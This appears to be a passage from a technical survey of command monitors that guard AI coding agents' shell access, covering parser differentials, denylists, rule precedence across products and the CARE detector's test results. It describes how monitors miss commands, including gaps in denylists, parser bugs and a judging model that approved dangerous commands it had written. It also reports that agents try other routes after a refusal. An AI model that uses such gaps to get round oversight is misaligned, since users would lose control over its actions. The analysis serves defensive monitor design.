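Some ordinary shell features lie higher on the ladder. A "here-document" lets a user give a program several lines of input, ending at a line that contains only a word the user has chosen. Lucas and colleagues class here-documents as beyond context-free grammars, because the end word can be anything and the parser has to match it exactly. Complete shell scripts are higher still, as the alias proof showed.

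Momot and colleagues therefore recommend that designers keep input languages within the deterministic context-free class. Sassaman and colleagues add that a parser must be powerful enough for its language. They criticize several tools that screen database queries using finite-state machines, which can't follow unlimited nesting. The designers of one such tool wrote that they hadn't found such nested constructions in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a popular database.

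Undecidability applies only to languages with infinitely many strings, and operating systems limit command length, so in principle someone could run the monitor's parser and the shell's on every possible command. But the comparison would never finish, because the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard give about 10^198 possible strings of 100 characters.

### The same strings with different structure

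Two parsers can accept exactly the same strings and still disagree about what they mean. In the shell, `||` means "run the next command if the last one failed", and `&&` means "run the next command if the last one succeeded". Consider this harmless line:

`true || echo one && echo two`

The shell groups from the left. The command `true` always succeeds, so the shell skips `echo one`, treats the left part as a success and runs `echo two`, which prints "two". Many programming languages give `&&` priority over `||`. A parser with that rule would group the two `echo` commands together and predict that the line prints nothing. Both parsers accept the line, and their grammars could accept exactly the same set of lines.

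How much the wrong grouping matters depends on how the monitor uses the tree. If it checks each command separately and allows the line only when all three are acceptable, the wrong grouping does no harm, because both trees contain the same three commands. If it skips commands that would never run according to its tree, it will fail to check `echo two`. Some monitors can therefore work without the shell's full tree, but every monitor must correctly identify the commands and the words in them.

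Theorists call two grammars structurally equivalent if they accept the same strings and give every string a tree of the same shape. This condition is stricter than plain equivalence, which requires only the same strings, but it is decidable for all context-free grammars, including those for which plain equivalence is undecidable. Ali and Smith describe the method, which dates from 1968. It adds a pair of brackets around whatever each grammar rule produces, so that the brackets in a string show the shape of its tree. The two grammars are structurally equivalent exactly when their bracketed versions describe the same strings. This can be checked because the brackets remove the need to guess, which makes the bracketed grammars deterministic, and equivalence is decidable for deterministic grammars.

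Ali and Smith suggest using this to look for parser differentials, and a monitor's designer could do so with context-free grammars for both parsers. A positive answer would show that the two parsers always build the same tree, but a negative answer would be less informative, since two grammars can group a list of words differently without affecting security.

The obstacle is getting the grammars, because no context-free grammar captures everything Bash's handwritten parsing code does. Matching trees also wouldn't have helped the library in the booking example, since both programs could build the same tree with two `room` entries and then use different entries.

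### How well the ladder fits real formats

Lucas and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a format's class is a good guide to how hard it is to handle safely, as LangSec's advice to stay low in the Chomsky hierarchy assumes. They classified 11 common formats and protocols, among them PDF, ZIP, PNG images and web requests. Only two, JSON and web addresses, are context-free. At least eight of the others contain features that a context-free grammar can't express.

 

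The most common of these features is the length field, a number that gives the size of what follows. In a toy format where `3aaa` is valid and `2aaa` isn't, a parser has to read the number and then count that many letters. No context-free grammar can describe this format if the number has no upper limit, but a programmer can check it in a few lines of code. Researchers have since defined classes of languages outside the Chomsky hierarchy to fit such formats. One of them, the calc-regular languages of 2017, includes length fields, and a parser can still read these languages in time proportional to the length of the input.

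LangSec's own papers disagree about how to classify Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data. Momot and colleagues recommend it as a format that developers can keep within the deterministic context-free class if they avoid complicated dependencies. Lucas and colleagues put it outside the context-free class. They conclude that most mathematical models of parsing are insufficient in practice, and suggest that the Chomsky hierarchy may not describe the formats people have designed.

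A low position on the ladder doesn't guarantee safety either. JSON belongs to a class for which equivalence is decidable, yet the double booking happened in JSON. The ladder classifies languages by which strings are valid, and the two programs agreed that the string was valid but read it differently. So for a shell monitor, the class of the full shell language matters less than whether someone can say exactly how the shell reads the commands the monitor allows.

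### Rice's theorem

Even if the monitor's parser matches the shell's perfectly, a separate result, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what the monitor can conclude. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs compute, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

The theorem concerns the results that programs compute, but the same reasoning applies to effects such as writing a file. If a checker could always tell whether a program will write to `done.txt`, we could use it to tell whether any program P stops. We would build a new program that runs P in a simulation, where P can't touch real files, and then writes to `done.txt`. The new program writes to the file if and only if P stops, so the checker would determine whether P stops, which is impossible to do for every program.

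The command `python3 totals.py` has one program name and one argument, with no variables, quotes or patterns, so the simplest kind of parser can read it. The monitor and the shell agree on every word. But `totals.py` could contain any Python program, so the monitor can't know from a correct parse what the command will do. It might print a sum or overwrite the spreadsheet it was supposed to add up.

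Simplifying the command language can remove the limit on comparing grammars, but not this one. A designer can avoid difficult syntax by allowing only plain words, but any allowed command that starts an interpreter, such as Python, still brings in a whole programming language. Momot and colleagues similarly warn about formats with embedded scripts, because nobody can detect all malicious code with certainty.

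Rice's theorem also applies to parsers, because parsers are programs. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly the valid inputs of some format. This is one reason LangSec's advocates want developers to generate parsers from grammars instead of writing them by hand and trying to verify them later.

Rice's theorem rules out a monitor that gives a correct yes or no for every script, but a person can still understand a particular program. Someone can read the source code of `wc` and establish that it reads files and prints counts. A monitor can then allow `wc` with arguments that someone has examined, and escalate `python3`.

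### What this means for a monitor

Sassaman and colleagues apply their theory to intrusion detection systems, which are similar to command monitors. An intrusion detection system watches the input to a vulnerable program for signs of attack, so it has to process that input as the program does. The researchers argue that adding such a system replaces one undecidable problem, whether the input is valid, with another, whether two programs process it in the same way. They call this "hardly an improvement in the long run". They also argue that undecidable problems don't allow the usual engineering compromise of a simple solution that handles most cases.

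This argument is persuasive as a warning against copying a complicated parser and hoping the copy will agree with the original, and the certificate and pickle cases support it. But it doesn't show that no sound monitor can exist, because the undecidability results only rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible pair of grammars or programs. A monitor's designer can do without such a procedure in several ways.

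**Proving one pair equivalent.** Whether the designer's monitor agrees with one particular version of Bash has a definite answer, and undecidability doesn't rule out proving it. *Leapfrog* (Doenges, Kappé and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that automatically finds such proofs for the parsers in network equipment. In one example, the tool proves that a simple parser, which reads the labels on a packet one at a time, accepts the same packets as a faster parser that reads them two at a time.

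Leapfrog uses a version of the side-by-side comparison for regular languages. The two example parsers have around 2^128 combined configurations, too many to list, so Leapfrog describes large groups of them with logical formulas and handles several steps at once. It constructs the proof inside Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but users still have to trust an outside solver and the code that translates questions for it. Doenges and colleagues also used Leapfrog to check the output of someone else's compiler.

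The method works because these parsers have a finite number of states and variables of fixed size. Bash has neither restriction, so a proof about Bash would take much more work. That work may be getting easier. Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg told the 2026 workshop that language models are now used everywhere to generate proofs about programs, and that writing the specifications has become the bottleneck. Writing one for a shell is hard because the POSIX standard leaves so much unspecified. And if the monitor and Bash disagree about any command, no proof of equivalence exists, and the designer has a bug to fix.

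**Escalating the hard cases.** An algorithm that decides a question must answer yes or no every time. A monitor can also escalate, and escalating never makes it unsound. It can therefore allow a small set of commands that its designer understands and escalate the rest.

For a small enough set, an algorithm can even check part of the designer's reasoning. Let A be the set of commands that the monitor allows, and let B be the set of commands that the shell reads in the way the monitor expects. The designer wants to know whether all of A lies inside B. If A is regular and B is deterministic context-free, an algorithm can settle this in three steps:

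1. Construct the set of all strings outside B, which is also deterministic context-free.
2. Construct the set of strings that are both in A and outside B, which is context-free.
3. Test whether that set is empty, which is decidable for context-free languages.

If the set is empty, the shell reads every allowed command as expected. This result is only as reliable as the description of B, which someone has to work out from the shell's documentation and code. The simplicity of A also matters, because if A and B are both deterministic context-free, whether one contains the other is undecidable, as Sassaman and colleagues note, though equivalence is decidable. A designer who allows only a few flat command forms can therefore get a guarantee that isn't generally available for nested ones.

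If no algorithm can decide which commands have only permitted effects, then every sound monitor that always reaches a verdict must hold back infinitely many permitted commands. If it held back only finitely many, its designer could list them as exceptions and get a monitor that is right about every command, which contradicts the assumption. Most of the commands held back may be ones that no agent would ever write. We can't tell from the theory how many useful commands are held back, so that has to be measured on real workloads.

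**Using one parser.** A system can avoid disagreement between parsers by using only one. Android's developers eventually did this by using the same parser to verify and install the package. Sassaman and colleagues describe a related approach in Dejector, a 2005 tool that protects databases from malicious queries. Dejector starts with PostgreSQL's own grammar and a set of known good queries. It removes every grammar rule that those queries don't need and generates a parser from the rest, which rejects queries with any other structure. Competing tools used a general SQL grammar, and their designers never proved that it matched the database's.

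Dejector works with only one revision of the database's parser, so an upgrade can make the two parsers disagree. A shell monitor that borrowed Bash's parser would have the same problem, and it would also need the same mode and options as the shell. Li's ShellPlan parses a command only once and starts the programs directly from the result, without a shell.

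## Denylists and pattern rules

Most users of coding agents write short text patterns, such as `git push *`, rather than grammars, and attach a verdict to each one. A denylist is a set of patterns with the verdict "deny". Other rules handle every command that the denylist doesn't match. Software can match such patterns reliably, but a match shows only how a command is written.

### How a rule matches

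Claude Code's rules are a good example because Anthropic documents them in detail. In the October 2026 version, a rule names a tool and gives a pattern in parentheses, so `Bash(npm test)` matches the shell command `npm test`. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. The examples below show only the pattern.

| Kind of rule | Pattern | Matches | Doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | `npm run build` | `npm run build` | `npm run test` |
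| Prefix | `ls *` | `ls` and `ls -la` | `lsof` |
| Wildcard | `git * main` | `git log --oneline main` and `git merge main` | `git status` |

Without the space in `ls *`, the pattern would also match `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. The Git wildcard rule is broader than it may look because the asterisk can stand for any operation, including `git merge`, which changes the project, as well as `git log`, which only displays history. Claude Code now warns users at startup if an allow rule has an asterisk where the operation would go.

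Before matching a command against its rules, Claude Code also splits a compound line into separate commands and removes certain wrappers. A rule for `npm test *` therefore matches `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same tests with a time limit.

This tidying is more limited for allow rules than for deny rules. In `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, the first word sets a variable for the program. An allow rule for `npm test` still matches because Claude Code lists that variable as safe, but most other variables would prevent the match. A deny rule for `npm test` matches whatever the variable is. For file links, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and the file it leads to, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

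This difference makes sense because when an allow rule misses a command it should have matched, the user usually sees an unnecessary prompt, but when a deny rule misses one, another rule may allow it.

### When two rules match

Claude Code always checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. Suppose a user denies `aws *`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. When the agent proposes `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code applies the deny rule, even though the allow rule is more specific.

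Let *D*, *K* and *A* be the sets of commands that match a deny, ask or allow rule, respectively. The rules then allow *A* \ (*D* ∪ *K*), meaning everything in *A* that is outside *D* and *K*. A new deny rule can only shrink this set, and no allow rule can restore what a deny rule removes. An administrator can therefore add a deny rule for a whole company without reading anyone's allow rules. The one exception is that on machines without an organization's settings or login, a user-installed extension can approve commands that a deny rule would block.

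The disadvantage is that users can't write a deny rule with an exception, such as "block all of `aws` except `aws s3 ls`". They can leave out the deny rule and allow only `aws s3 ls`. In Manual mode, where Claude Code asks before most commands, it then asks before running other `aws` commands instead of refusing them.

Other products settle conflicts differently:

- **Codex** applies the most restrictive matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*.
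- **OpenCode**, an open-source agent, applies the last matching rule in the file, as OpenCode's *Permissions* explains.
- **Gemini CLI**, Google's command-line agent, gives each rule a priority number, and Google's *Policy engine* specifies that the highest number wins.
- **Docker's agent** checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to Docker.

The same pair of rules can therefore lead to different verdicts. The table shows what happens when an agent proposes `git status`, which only reports a project's state.

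| Product | Ask about `git *`, allow `git status` | Deny `git *`, allow `git status` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Deny |
| Codex | Ask | Deny |
| Docker's agent | Allow | Deny |
| OpenCode | Depends on which rule comes last | Depends on which rule comes last |
| Gemini CLI | Depends on the priority numbers | Depends on the priority numbers |

OpenCode makes exceptions easy to write, but a broad allow rule near the end of the file overrides every earlier deny rule for the same commands. In Gemini CLI, an administrator's rules always outrank a user's, so an administrator's allow rule can override a user's deny rule. Google's earlier system always checked its blocklist first, but *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* now says that list is deprecated in favor of the numbered rules.

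Codex's rules match the first few words of the argument list, whereas Claude Code's match the command's text. Extra spaces between words therefore make no difference in Codex, but word order does. For example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`.

### Form and effect

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) defines a deny rule as a yes-or-no test on a command and its arguments. The test depends on how the command is written, not on what it does to the machine. But the person who wrote the rule usually wants to prevent an effect, such as losing a file or publishing unfinished code.

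Let *F* be the set of commands that match a rule, and let *E* be the set of commands that can have the unwanted effect. The rule blocks the effect completely only if *F* contains every command in *E*. *F* is easy to determine from the pattern. A pattern with asterisks describes a regular language, so an algorithm can check whether two denylists block the same commands. *E* is much harder to determine because it depends on what programs do, and Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides this for every program.

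Suppose a user wants to stop an agent from listing the files in a folder and writes a deny rule for `ls *`. The rule also blocks `ls --version`, which only prints a version number. But it doesn't block most of the other software that can list files, including search tools, archive programs, text editors and every general-purpose scripting language. An agent that used one of these wouldn't be disguising anything, because listing files is one of their normal functions.

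The user could add more rules, but *E* keeps growing. Developers often install new programs, projects can include their own scripts, and an agent can write a script and then run it. Each of these can add commands to *E* without changing *F*, so a list that was complete last week may have a gap today.

Anthropic says Claude Code's file rules have this limit. A rule against reading a file also applies to shell commands that Claude Code recognizes as file readers, such as `cat` and `head`. It doesn't apply to a Python script that opens the file, because the command that starts the script doesn't have to mention the file.

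Even Anthropic has had to keep extending its own lists. In a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation, a rule allowing the search program `find` doesn't cover its options for running commands or deleting files. By October, the documentation also excluded options that write files and one that takes the search locations from a file. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code added a check on files that a command reads through redirection, and version 2.1.269 added one on files that the program `tee` writes. The people making these additions know the product well and work on it full time, unlike most people who write denylists.

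Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub. For each of seven kinds of file operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the denylists meant to block it failed to block it fully.

How worrying that is depends on the threat. An incomplete denylist offers little protection from an attacker, who needs only one gap. For an agent that makes honest mistakes, the risk depends on how often the list fails to block them. The share of incomplete lists doesn't measure this, because most lists could be incomplete and still block nearly all accidents.

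### What Anthropic recommends instead

Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes, and that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". A command written another way can run the same program, and the rule may not match it.

The company recommends its sandbox for limits on files and network access that don't depend on a command's text. It recommends a "PreToolUse hook" for users who want to inspect the text with their own logic. This is a user-supplied program that Claude Code runs before each action. The hook can block the action, force a prompt or skip the prompt, but a matching deny or ask rule still applies if the hook approves.

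The sandbox is the stronger of these two recommendations. A hook can use a proper parser or look up a file's location, so it can make much finer distinctions than a pattern can. But it still runs before the command does, so it has to predict the command's effects. The sandbox limits the program while it runs, so Anthropic can claim that it holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

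A user might try to restrict the download program `curl` to one site with a rule that allows the command only when that site's address comes right after `curl`. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile because ordinary variations, such as an option before the address or a short link that redirects to the same site, prevent a match. It suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and having the agent fetch pages through a separate built-in tool, which checks the site's name. Other programs can still reach the network, so users who need the restriction to hold also need the sandbox's list of permitted sites.

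If a user tells Claude in conversation not to push code, the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode treats that as a reason to block a push. The instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so on another page of the documentation Anthropic advises users who want a "hard guarantee" to add a deny rule. The rule stays in force for the whole session and reliably blocks the commands that match it, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that every way of pushing code will match.

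### The case for denylists

Denylists are easiest to defend when the agent makes mistakes but nobody is manipulating it. Such an agent mostly writes commands in their usual form, so a few rules can catch many accidents. Accidents also far outnumber prompt injections in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

Claude Code has a built-in check of this kind for the deletion commands `rm` and `rmdir`. If one of them targets the user's home directory, the root of the file system or another critical location, no allow rule can approve it. By default, the check applies even in the mode that skips nearly all other prompts. In May, Anthropic called an earlier version a "circuit breaker against model error". Anthropic now acknowledges that the check can miss some commands and that other programs can delete the same directories. The check is still useful against a model that has simply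 got a path wrong.

Rules can fail even without an attacker, because agents look for another route after a refusal and may try a command that no rule covers. A good rejection message can help when the agent is trying to follow the user's wishes, but it won't stop an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. In Codex, a rule can include a reason, and OpenAI recommends that a forbidding rule name an alternative, such as a different search program. Gemini CLI can also send the model a custom message explaining why it blocked a command.

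Denylists are also fast, whatever the threat, because comparing a command with a few dozen patterns takes almost no time. Anthropic's classifier typically has to read part of the conversation and return an answer before the command can run. A narrow deny rule also blocks little useful work. Someone who never wants an agent to publish code can block `git push *` and lose nothing, and the rule still works if the user later turns off the permission prompts.

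A third advantage is that people can read the rules. Developers can keep them with a project's code, review changes to them and see why a command failed. Codex lets authors attach examples that should or shouldn't match, and it checks these when it loads the rules. Such checks help guard against honest mistakes by the rules' author, which are easy to make. Claude Code, for instance, accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)` but never applies it to file edits, because it checks those only against rules that begin with `Edit`. Readable rules can also help an attacker, who can study a published denylist and look for what it leaves out.

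Finally, a denylist can supplement a stronger limit by blocking things that the limit has to permit. Suppose an agent needs to download code from GitHub but should never upload any. Claude Code's sandbox can allow network access only to GitHub, but by default it checks only the site's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. A deny rule for `git push *` blocks the usual upload command, and Claude Code applies deny rules even when the sandbox setting lets other commands run without a prompt. The sandbox then protects against an attacker who wants to send data to other sites, while the deny rule protects against an agent that publishes the user's work by mistake. The deny rule is a weak defense against an attacker who is steering the agent and wants to upload to GitHub itself. Running the agent without credentials that permit uploads is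 a better defense in that case.

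## Monitors that build a syntax tree

The asterisk in a pattern such as `npm test *` could match text that includes a second command. A monitor that compared the pattern with the whole line would then allow a line that runs the tests and does something unrelated afterward. Many products therefore parse the line to find every command in it, then apply the user's rules to each one.

### How the method works

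This harmless line shows the state of a project and then prints the time:

`git status && echo "Done at $(date)"`

A tree-building monitor handles it in four steps:

1. Parse the line into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts nest.
2. Collect every simple command in the tree, including commands inside other commands.
3. Compare each command with the rules.
4. Allow the line only if every command passes.

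The example contains three commands, because the shell runs `date` to complete the text for `echo`:

```
&&
├─ git status
└─ echo "Done at $(date)"
   └─ date
```

Suppose the user has allowed `git status` and `echo *`. No rule covers `date`, so the monitor prompts the user for approval. If the user also allows `date`, the monitor allows the whole line. A deny rule blocks the line if it matches anywhere in the tree.

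JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist* (November 2026), which documents the company's coding agent Junie, states that a rule allows a command "only when every command it runs is allowed". Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, works the same way by default, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

A syntax tree fixes several weaknesses of text patterns. In `git commit -m "Fix login && logout"`, the `&&` is part of the commit message. A parser that follows the quoting rules keeps the line as one command, while splitting at every `&&` would cut it in two. A parser can also follow commands nested to any depth, which patterns with asterisks can't do because they describe only regular languages. Finally, a parser separates a redirection from a program's arguments, so the monitor can check the file the shell will write.

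Even if a monitor finds every command in a line, it can't predict the line's effect without knowing what each program does.

### Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Claude Code splits a line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and line breaks, according to Anthropic. Its deny and ask rules also apply to commands inside loops and nested commands. If a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because it already treats `git status` as read-only. That rule then applies to `npm test` whatever comes before the `&&`.

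Claude Code removes a fixed list of wrappers, such as `timeout`. The list includes `xargs`, which builds a command from its input, but only when `xargs` has no options. For some other wrappers, such as `watch`, a rule that ends in an asterisk can't approve the command. Development tools such as `devbox run` are on neither list, so a rule for `devbox run *` approves whatever command follows. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`.

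Claude Code checks a redirection as if the agent were reading or writing the file directly. A rule that allows `git commit *` therefore doesn't cover a file that receives the command's output. If the name of that file starts with `~` or contains a pattern, the user has to approve the redirection. Expansion also affects which commands run without a prompt. `wc -l src/*.py` runs without one because every option of `wc` only reads. `sort *.txt` prompts the user because `sort` has an option that writes files, and the pattern could expand to a file name that looks like that option.

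Codex splits far fewer lines. It splits only sequences of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`, and then applies the strictest verdict that any part receives. If a script contains a variable, a filename pattern, a redirection, a nested command or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as one call to Bash with a single long argument. An allow rule for `git add` doesn't match that call, so Codex's other settings decide what happens. Li found the same restriction in the November 2026 version.

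A wrong "allow" can do more harm in Codex than in some other products, because an allow rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company uses such rules for its own engineers' common commands.

Gemini CLI splits lines at `&&`, `||` and `;`, and blocks the whole line if its rules disallow any part. By default, it also prompts the user about every redirection, even if a rule allows the command. To skip that prompt, a rule's author must permit redirection in the rule itself. In a chain of commands, each part that uses redirection needs this permission. Consumer accounts lost access to Gemini CLI on June 18, 2026, when Google directed those users to its Antigravity products (*Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*). Business subscribers kept their access.

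### A second grammar, and sometimes a third reading

After Gemini CLI checks its tree, it passes the original text to `bash -c`, and Bash parses it again. Writing the rules more carefully can't help if the tree is wrong, so a monitor that builds a tree is still vulnerable to parser differentials.

Five of the eight products in Li's study, as well as VS Code, get their trees from tree-sitter, a parsing library that many text editors use. A mistake in a shared grammar can affect several products. Li found an error in tree-sitter's Bash grammar that hid a second command from Gemini CLI and Mistral's agent, Vibe. Li reported it to the developers in November 2026 and withheld the details.

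A monitor can also use a grammar for the wrong shell. VS Code uses the Bash grammar to parse commands for the zsh and fish shells. The tree for `wc -l $f` is the same in Bash and zsh, but the arguments `wc` receives can differ. Fish has its own syntax. Microsoft acknowledges this limitation and calls automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

Many monitors also rewrite commands into a standard, or canonical, form so that one rule covers several ways of writing the same command. Claude Code, for example, reduces `timeout 30 npm test` to `npm test`. The rewriting depends on how each wrapper, such as `timeout`, interprets its arguments. `command npm test` runs the tests, while `command -v npm` only looks up `npm`. Claude Code removes `command` from the first and leaves the second unchanged, which required its developers to know about that difference.

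The monitor judges the rewritten command, but the shell runs the original, so the verdict is reliable only if both have the same relevant effects in every state the monitor might face. The rewriting procedure adds a third interpretation of the command to those of the monitor's parser and the shell.

Leaving out the rewriting also causes a problem, because a deny rule for `npm test` then wouldn't match the same command run with a time limit. The risk from a rewriting error depends on how the monitor uses the rewritten command. If it checks both forms and uses the rewritten one only to find extra reasons to block, an error causes at most an unnecessary prompt or a missed chance to block. If it allows a command because the rewritten form looks harmless, the same error can make it allow a command it should have blocked.

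### What failing closed can catch

A monitor that fails closed asks the user to approve some commands it can't parse. Claude Code, for example, always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis doesn't parse commands that long. It also won't split a line that ends in `&&`, so a rule for `npm *` doesn't approve `npm test &&`. Junie asks about every command that spans several lines, unless the line breaks are inside quotes or after a backslash.

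The rule has to cover both the parser and the code that uses it. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft from July 2026, describes a small parser that finds the names of the programs in a line and helps decide what Copilot may run. The parser has to return a result even for malformed text, such as text with an unclosed quote. If it finds no names and no rule matches the exact line, the code that uses the parser has to deny the request. GitHub also forbids developers to treat any names the parser finds as proof that a command is safe.

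Failing closed works only when something signals a problem:

| What the monitor's parser does | Effect on a permitted line | Effect on a prohibited line |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it correctly | The rules decide | The rules decide |
| Reports an error | An unnecessary prompt | A prompt, which the user may still approve |
| Returns a wrong but complete tree | A verdict on the wrong commands | Possibly a false allow |

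A parser can misread a command and still return a well-formed tree, which gives the monitor no error to act on. For example, a parser that groups `true || echo one && echo two` incorrectly still returns a tree with all three commands. The mistake in tree-sitter's grammar was more serious because the tree left out a command.

A designer can reduce this risk by escalating commands that contain constructs parsers are likely to disagree about, even when the monitor's own parser reports no error. Codex's restriction to plain words has this effect. It is probably also one reason Codex held back so many read-only commands in Li's test.

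In *Allow list not respected at all*, a thread by shteren on Google's forum, users complain that Antigravity ignores their allow lists and stops at almost every command with a pipe or redirection. Someone who replied had seen the same problem with the allow list and had already passed it to the engineers, so the behavior may be a bug rather than a deliberate choice.

### CARE

CARE, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, combines a syntax tree with information about programs and files. It handles Bash and the simpler `sh` on Linux, and gives each command a risk score instead of relying on a user's allow rules. It first rewrites the command into a canonical form in a single pass, without running any of it. This pass would reduce `sh -c "ls src"` to `ls src`, for example. It also simplifies quotation marks and decodes some disguised text. CARE also keeps the original words so that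 later checks can use both versions.

It then collects four kinds of evidence, each with a score between 0 and 1:

- **Structure.** A parser called bashlex builds the tree. An ordinary pipe scores 0.05, a nested command 0.30, and a pipe that sends text to an interpreter 1.00.
- **Program.** A list of about 250 program names sorts them into risk classes. `ls` scores 0, `cp` 0.15 and the file-transfer program `rsync` 0.40. Certain options raise the score, and an unlisted program gets 0.35.
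- **Paths.** Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10 and writing one scores 0.70. Reading or writing a file of credentials scores at least 0.85, and work inside the project scores 0.
- **Known patterns.** CARE compares the command with 139 rules, most of them from public catalogs of attack techniques. The score depends on the source of the rule and its authors' confidence in it.

The total is a weighted sum:

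score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as borderline. The table below applies the published values to `cp report.txt backup.txt` and shows an example from Liu and colleagues in which `rsync` copies a finished build to another machine.

| Evidence | `cp` example | `rsync` example |
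|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0 | 0 |
| Program | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Paths | 0 | 0 |
| Known patterns | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.045 | 0.345 |
| Verdict | Allow | Borderline |

CARE immediately denies some borderline commands, such as any that touch a credentials file. It sends the others, with the evidence, to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which is instructed to label unclear cases "dangerous". In the `rsync` example, the model labeled the command "safe" and CARE allowed the transfer.

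CARE's F1 score of 85.64 percent and false-positive rate of 0.91 percent come from its main test set, where its average delay was 2.32 milliseconds. The abstract calls this set balanced, but it contains 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. CARE's exact recall, the share of dangerous commands that it caught, follows from these figures. With TP for dangerous commands caught, FN for dangerous commands missed and FP for safe commands blocked,

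F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The false-positive rate gives FP = 3, and TP + FN = 220. Solving for TP gives 167 dangerous commands caught and 53 missed, so the recall is 75.91 percent, the same as the detection rate that Liu and colleagues report.

The tree contributed little to this result. When Liu and colleagues removed it from a version without the language model, recall fell from 75.91 to 73.18 percent, which is six fewer commands caught. Removing the knowledge about programs cut recall to 42.27 percent, and removing the knowledge about paths cut it to 52.73 percent. Most of the test commands came from public collections of attacks, though. The tree would probably matter more against attackers who tailor a command to one monitor's parser.

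### Why a good detector isn't a sound monitor

Any one of the 53 missed commands is enough to show that CARE isn't sound for a policy that prohibits what the researchers labeled dangerous. The F1 score measures how well a detector classifies the commands in a sample, but an attacker can look for the kind the detector misses.

The scoring system also makes misses likely when CARE has little information about a command, because CARE blocks only on evidence of danger. An unlisted program adds only 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 to the score. That is below the threshold of 0.15, so CARE allows the command unless other evidence raises the score. A sound monitor would need evidence that the command is safe before allowing it, and a tree-building monitor with allow rules would ask for approval to run the same program.

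Liu and colleagues also tested the version without the language model at a lower threshold of 0.10. Recall rose to 96.82 percent, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.82 to 23.10 percent. Unlisted programs probably account for a large part of both increases, because their basic score lies between the two thresholds. CARE still missed seven of the 220 dangerous commands.

CARE also fails closed only in part. If bashlex can't parse a command, CARE denies it only when the text contains a word from a high-risk list. In a test with 65 dangerous Bash commands, bashlex failed to parse 11 percent. Liu and colleagues write that CARE blocks such commands, but they report a detection rate of 89 percent for the same test, which is the rate you would get if CARE had missed exactly the commands that bashlex couldn't parse. They may have counted parsing failures separately, but the published figures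 don't show whether they did.

Dangerous commands are also much rarer in practice than in the test set. Liu and colleagues consider 10,000 commands, of which 100 (1 percent) are dangerous. CARE would catch about 76 of the dangerous commands, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. Fewer than half of its blocks would be correct, compared with 98 percent in the test. CARE may still be worth using, because it prevents three quarters of the dangerous commands and blocks few harmless ones, but the user needs another defense against the dangerous commands it misses.

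In a separate experiment, researchers used attack prompts to make Qwen3-Coder-30B write 600 dangerous commands, then ran them in an isolated container. Without a monitor, 449 (74.83 percent) ran successfully. With a version of CARE that has no language model and blocks all borderline commands, 224 (37.33 percent) did. With full CARE, 315 (52.50 percent) did. The abstract gives the 37.33 percent figure but not the higher one for full CARE.

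The language model made the result worse because CARE consults it only about commands that the other version would block. The model can therefore release a command but can't block one that the scoring missed. This helped on the main test set, where the model released three harmless `rsync` transfers and nothing dangerous. In the attack experiment, the published rates imply that it released 92 commands, 91 of which ran successfully. The same model had written those commands, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this made it more likely to accept them.

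### Language models that judge every command

The same study tested six monitors that send every command to a language model. Three use Qwen3-Coder-30B. LLMJudge gives the model a list of seven kinds of danger, PromptOnly gives it a general safety instruction, and NeMo Guardrails uses a prompt from an existing safety framework. The other three are safety classifiers from IBM, Meta and OpenAI that weren't designed specifically for shell commands.

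| Monitor | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average delay | Attack commands that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE without a language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms | 37.33% |
| Full CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms | 52.50% |
| LLMJudge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms | 51.33% |
| PromptOnly | 63.18% | 17.02% | 47.97 ms | 52.17% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 58.18% | 7.60% | 95.23 ms | 53.67% |
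| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms | 26.33% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50.23 ms | 70.00% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 30.00% | 1.82% | 459.89 ms | 70.33% |

The last column comes from the attack experiment and the others from the main test set. Full CARE did better than LLMJudge on every measure from the main set, but the two did about equally well in the attack experiment. CARE's clearest advantage was that it interrupted useful work less often. Over 300 ordinary shell tasks, it blocked one command and LLMJudge blocked 44.

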